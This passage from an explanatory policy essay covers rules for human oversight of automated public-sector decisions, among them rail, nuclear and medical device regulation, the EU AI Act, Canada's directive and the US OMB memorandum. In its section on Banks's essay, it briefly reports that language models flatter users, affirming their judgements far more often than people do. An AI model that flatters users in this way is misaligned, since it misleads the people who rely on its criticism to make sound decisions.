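A law should state which of the nine possible roles the human in the loop has. If legislators can't agree on a role, they can require the designer or the agency to name one. Crootof and colleagues expect companies to resist, since few will admit that a driver is there to take the blame. They suggest lighter scrutiny for those that defend their answer well and fines for those that refuse to answer or mislead.

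Lawmakers should also consider the conditions in which people use automated scores. Many American states require doctors and pharmacists to consult software that monitors prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. The company behind one such score, NarxCare, says the score does not replace a doctor's judgement. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, even though researchers worry that the software mistakes cancer patients for people collecting drugs from several doctors. The doctor may already know that the score is wrong, so better training would not help much and the threat of prosecution would have to change.

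The remaining recommendation is to regulate the person, the software and the organisation as one system. Crootof and colleagues apply this to police facial recognition, without endorsing the use of that technology. If the human is there to prevent false arrests, the rules might set a minimum accuracy for the software and require tests of whether people can correct its errors. They might also specify reviewers' training and protect the jobs of those who report problems. These rules would not reduce the power the technology gives the police, and Crootof and colleagues warn that adding a reviewer to reduce that power could be "ethics washing".

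The two proposals complement each other fairly well. Green's proposal could stop an agency from buying a system whose flaws no reviewer can fix. The proposal by Crootof and colleagues would improve the systems that pass Green's test and specify what the agency's evidence has to show.

### What rail, nuclear and device regulators already require

American rail regulations show how detailed such rules can be. They cover positive train control, which stops a train automatically to prevent an accident. The eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, sets out what designers must do about the person in the cab:

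- **Keep the driver involved.** The driver has to start the actions that operate the train and stay "in-the-loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time. The system must explain its automatic actions promptly and warn the driver before it needs a response.
- **Limit the information.** The driver should never have to remember more than three "chunks" of information at once. Designers must also test whether decision aids bring a clear benefit, such as better decisions or time saved.
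- **Keep up manual skills.** Drivers have to start and stop trains by hand on a suitable number of trips. They must also drive manually for a four-hour work period, spend at least four hours in a simulator, or use another method that the regulator approves.
- **Write down assumptions about people.** The railroad must document what its risk assessment assumes about human performance, in a form that it can later compare with experience.

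Crootof and colleagues note that the rules on displays even limit the number of colours to seven. An independent reviewer who had no part in the design may also have to assess the product's safety, and must report any information the supplier refused to provide.

A benefits agency could easily adopt the practice of writing down its assumptions. Suppose its software makes 100 errors a week and the agency assumes that caseworkers catch 80, leaving 20. A test with planted errors later shows that they catch only 40, so 60 families a week get a wrong decision, three times as many as the agency planned for. Because the original figure is on file, managers could hardly deny relying on it, and an inspector would know that the approval was based on a mistake.

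Another rail rule requires the design to keep the train safe even if the driver does not follow procedures. A comparable rule for benefits might stop the software from cutting off a payment merely because a caseworker failed to object in time.

Nuclear regulation leaves much of the detail out of the rules themselves. Since the Three Mile Island accident, some applicants for reactor construction permits have had to submit a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse the permit, explains this standard in 563 pages of guidelines that it can revise more easily than a regulation.

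Medical device rules come closest to requiring the evidence Green wants. For certain devices, the Food and Drug Administration requires tests with human users to confirm that the design and labelling are "sufficient for effective use by the intended user". These include chest-compression machines and software that simulates blood flow in the heart's arteries. Regulators have therefore long required evidence about users before some products, including software, go on sale. A similar rule for benefits software could require the vendor to show that ordinary caseworkers notice errors on the actual screen. The vendor couldn't know how many files an agency would give each caseworker, so the agency would have to repeat the test under its own workload.

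Jones's criticism of rail safety legislation doesn't contradict Crootof and colleagues, who praise the detailed design rules rather than the decision to automate.

They acknowledge that their examples have limits. Such heavy regulation is easier to justify when failures kill people, and a train crash is much easier to notice than a wrongly refused benefit. But Robodebt's refunds alone would have paid for a lot of testing.

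### How existing laws compare

Crootof and colleagues cited the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as a cautionary example. It split duties between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it (the deployer), so nobody was responsible for the whole system, and the deployer only had to follow the manual's instructions on oversight. The final Act fixed part of this. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent, trained and supported, and Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system.

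Article 27 covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The deployer has to describe how and how often it will use the system, whom it may affect, the likely harms, the human oversight measures, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It has to send the result to the market surveillance authority, but it doesn't have to justify using AI, show that the oversight works, or wait for approval. Like the Act's other duties for the uses in Annex III, this one does not apply until December 2027.

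Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers administrative decisions by federal agencies. An agency answers a questionnaire that includes its reasons for automating, and the answers put the system on one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, and staff need recurring training. The agency must test for bias before launch, have experts review all but the lowest-impact systems, and publish the assessment. Systems at the highest level also need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. This approval is fairly close to Green's second stage, although ministers who want savings may not be very critical.

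#### The American rules as they now stand

In the United States, the current rules for federal agencies come from an April 2025 memorandum by the Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, which oversees agencies for the president. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compare the two and find more continuity than the politics would suggest. The new version gives bias and equity less priority and drops many education systems from the list of uses that agencies must presume to be risky. But it keeps most of the structure, including the duty to stop using a system that fails the minimum practices. (Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum, so has some reason to stress its survival.)

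The memorandum applies its safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. An agency must test such a system before use and complete an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train and assess its operators, and provide suitable human oversight. It must let the public comment and, "when appropriate", offer a timely human review and appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this.

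Under OMB's rules, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, which avoids a familiar loophole. But an agency can still argue that the output is not a *principal* basis for the decision, much as New York employers can claim that a score is only one factor. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office has advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. That may be right for a tool that checks forms for missing pages, but it is harder to justify for one whose rankings recruiters nearly always follow.

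Another gap is that the definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was such a rule, so an American agency could repeat that scheme without any of these safeguards.

| What the proposals ask for | EU, Article 27 | Canada's Directive | US, OMB memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason to use the system at all | No | Yes | Expected benefit over the existing process |
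| A test of the software before use | Left mostly to the provider | Yes, including for bias | Yes |
| A stated role for the reviewer | Only a description of oversight measures | Final decision at high impact levels | "Suitable" oversight |
| Evidence before use that the review works | No | No | Not expressly |
| Approval from outside the agency | No | Ministers, for the highest level | No |

The omission in the fourth row is the most serious. OMB comes closest to filling it, because it requires agencies to assess their operators and requires tests to reflect "expected real-world outcomes". One official could reasonably read this as requiring a trial with caseworkers, while another could satisfy it with a test of the software's accuracy and a quiz at the end of a training course.

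### Distrust the overseer too

Most of these rules rely on training to make overseers trustworthy. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux instead assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies don't expect officials to be wise and honest, so they hold elections, limit terms of office and let courts review decisions. Laux proposes treating AI overseers the same way, under six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency.

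At a benefits agency, a caseworker might have to give reasons, move to other work after a fixed period, and share the most serious decisions with a colleague. Claimants could appeal, and the agency would publish its error rates.

Collective decisions can catch errors that one person would miss, especially if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. In that case, if each of two caseworkers misses 40 per cent of errors, both miss only 16 per cent. But two people who see the same misleading score will often make the same mistake, and each may relax because the other is checking. The second caseworker should at least decide without seeing the first one's answer. Even then, the agency pays for twice the work, so it can afford to require two caseworkers only for decisions such as fraud accusations.

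Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, asks which relationships help an overseer do well. In this account, a caseworker's expertise develops through dealings with colleagues, the people who build the software and the people their decisions affect, and does not simply carry over from job to job. AI can weaken these ties. A caseworker who sees a precise-looking score may not ask a colleague, and one who consults a chatbot may get flattery instead of criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did.

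Neither this short theoretical essay nor the study of chatbots measures whether caseworkers who talk to each other catch more errors, but the essay helps explain failures that a trial with isolated participants would miss. In Allegheny, individual workers resisted the faulty scores, but this did not fix the fault. A regular meeting with the developers might have revealed that several people were seeing scores that didn't fit the records. Robodebt's managers removed another line of communication when they left the telephone number off the letters.

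Laux's and Banks's ideas can conflict. Rotating caseworkers every six months makes it harder for bad habits to settle in, but it also breaks up a team just as its members have learned whom to ask. An agency could instead rotate the auditors and keep the team together.

### What the extra rules would cost

Delay does harm if the new system is better than the old one. Suppose caseworkers decide 80 of every 100 claims correctly and a well-tested system would decide 90 correctly. An agency that handles 100,000 claims a year would make 10,000 more wrong decisions if approval took a year. Green's default of leaving decisions to people in doubtful cases is therefore not always the cautious choice.

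The calculation works only if the figure of 90 is accurate, and the agency has to prove that it is. Delaying Robodebt by a year would have been a good thing. Green would also apply the procedure only when the stakes are above some threshold. A sensible threshold would depend partly on whether the agency can undo a mistake, since a late parking permit is easier to put right than an eviction.

A pilot works as a safeguard only if someone has decided beforehand which result would stop the project. OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. An agency may well need a pilot to find out how its caseworkers behave. But Robodebt had pilots too, and the department expanded the scheme even though most recipients in the pilots never made contact.

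#### Who guards the procedure

The American rules also rely on officials with mixed duties. A chief AI officer must promote the use of AI in the agency, but also oversees compliance and can waive the safeguards. OMB limits this power somewhat by requiring the officer to find in writing that a safeguard would increase risk overall or get in the way of critical operations, report the waiver within 30 days and publish a summary.

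The Department of Homeland Security has gone further with a new policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, even the prohibitions. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) describes the change and reports alarm among experts. Green has in mind stricter prohibitions than ones an agency's own official can waive.

A vote by elected representatives is harder to bypass, but a majority may still approve a system that treats a minority badly, because most voters never deal with a fraud investigation or a child welfare hotline. People who lose the vote still need courts and anti-discrimination law.

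### What happened to local surveillance ordinances

Green's model for public approval has had mixed results in other American cities. San Diego passed an ordinance in 2022 that also covered technology already in use, which meant hundreds of reviews, and departments fell behind. The council gave them more time in 2023 and narrowed the ordinance in 2024. In 2023 it also approved streetlight cameras with licence plate readers, against the advice of its privacy advisory board. Some may see that as a failure of oversight and others as an elected council doing its job, but the public at least heard the argument before the council decided.

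San Francisco voters weakened the procedure in March 2024 by passing a ballot measure that lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it. This reverses Green's sequence, and by the time the police submit a policy, they have bought the equipment and come to depend on it.

A 2022 New Orleans ordinance limited facial recognition to searches for particular suspects in violent crimes and required the police to report its use to the city council. In May 2025, *The Washington Post* revealed that officers had received live alerts for two years from a private network of cameras that scanned faces in the street. The arrests that followed did not appear in the reports to the council, which depended on the police to disclose their own violations.

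These cities' experience suggests that a procedure should start with new and high-stakes systems, so that a backlog doesn't discredit it. It also needs someone with the power to inspect systems, and it has to cover services that an agency uses without buying them.

#### When the assessment is the formality

An impact assessment can become as tokenistic as a caseworker's signature. The official who completes it usually wants the project to go ahead, and can write "trained staff will review all outputs" without knowing how long staff will have to review each one. Article 27 requires the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire, with an automated tool, to make compliance simpler. This will help small public bodies, but it may also produce many identical answers.

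Asking for numbers would make this harder. The form could require the minutes available for each case, the hit and false-alarm rates from a test with the agency's own staff, and the name of whoever ran the test. An official could still invent the figures, but an inspector could find out by repeating the test.

### If nobody believes in human review any more

The proposals also carry a political risk. Green does not want agencies simply to remove human oversight and let algorithms run alone, but an agency short of money could cite the evidence that reviewers do badly and ignore the rest of the argument. Budget cuts are already putting pressure on oversight. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that view from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture.

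Poor review can still be better than none. Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong far less often when a person had reviewed them than when they were fully automated, though the reviewed ones were still wrong very often. An agency that dropped its reviewers because they made too many errors could end up with a much higher error rate.

An agency should therefore have to show that reviewers improve its decisions before it relies on them, and that its decisions will be no worse without reviewers before it removes them. It could test both claims on the same closed cases. It would also have to check what else the reviewers had been doing, such as explaining decisions to claimants or slowing down mass refusals. If it can prove neither claim, it hasn't shown that it should be using the software for those decisions.
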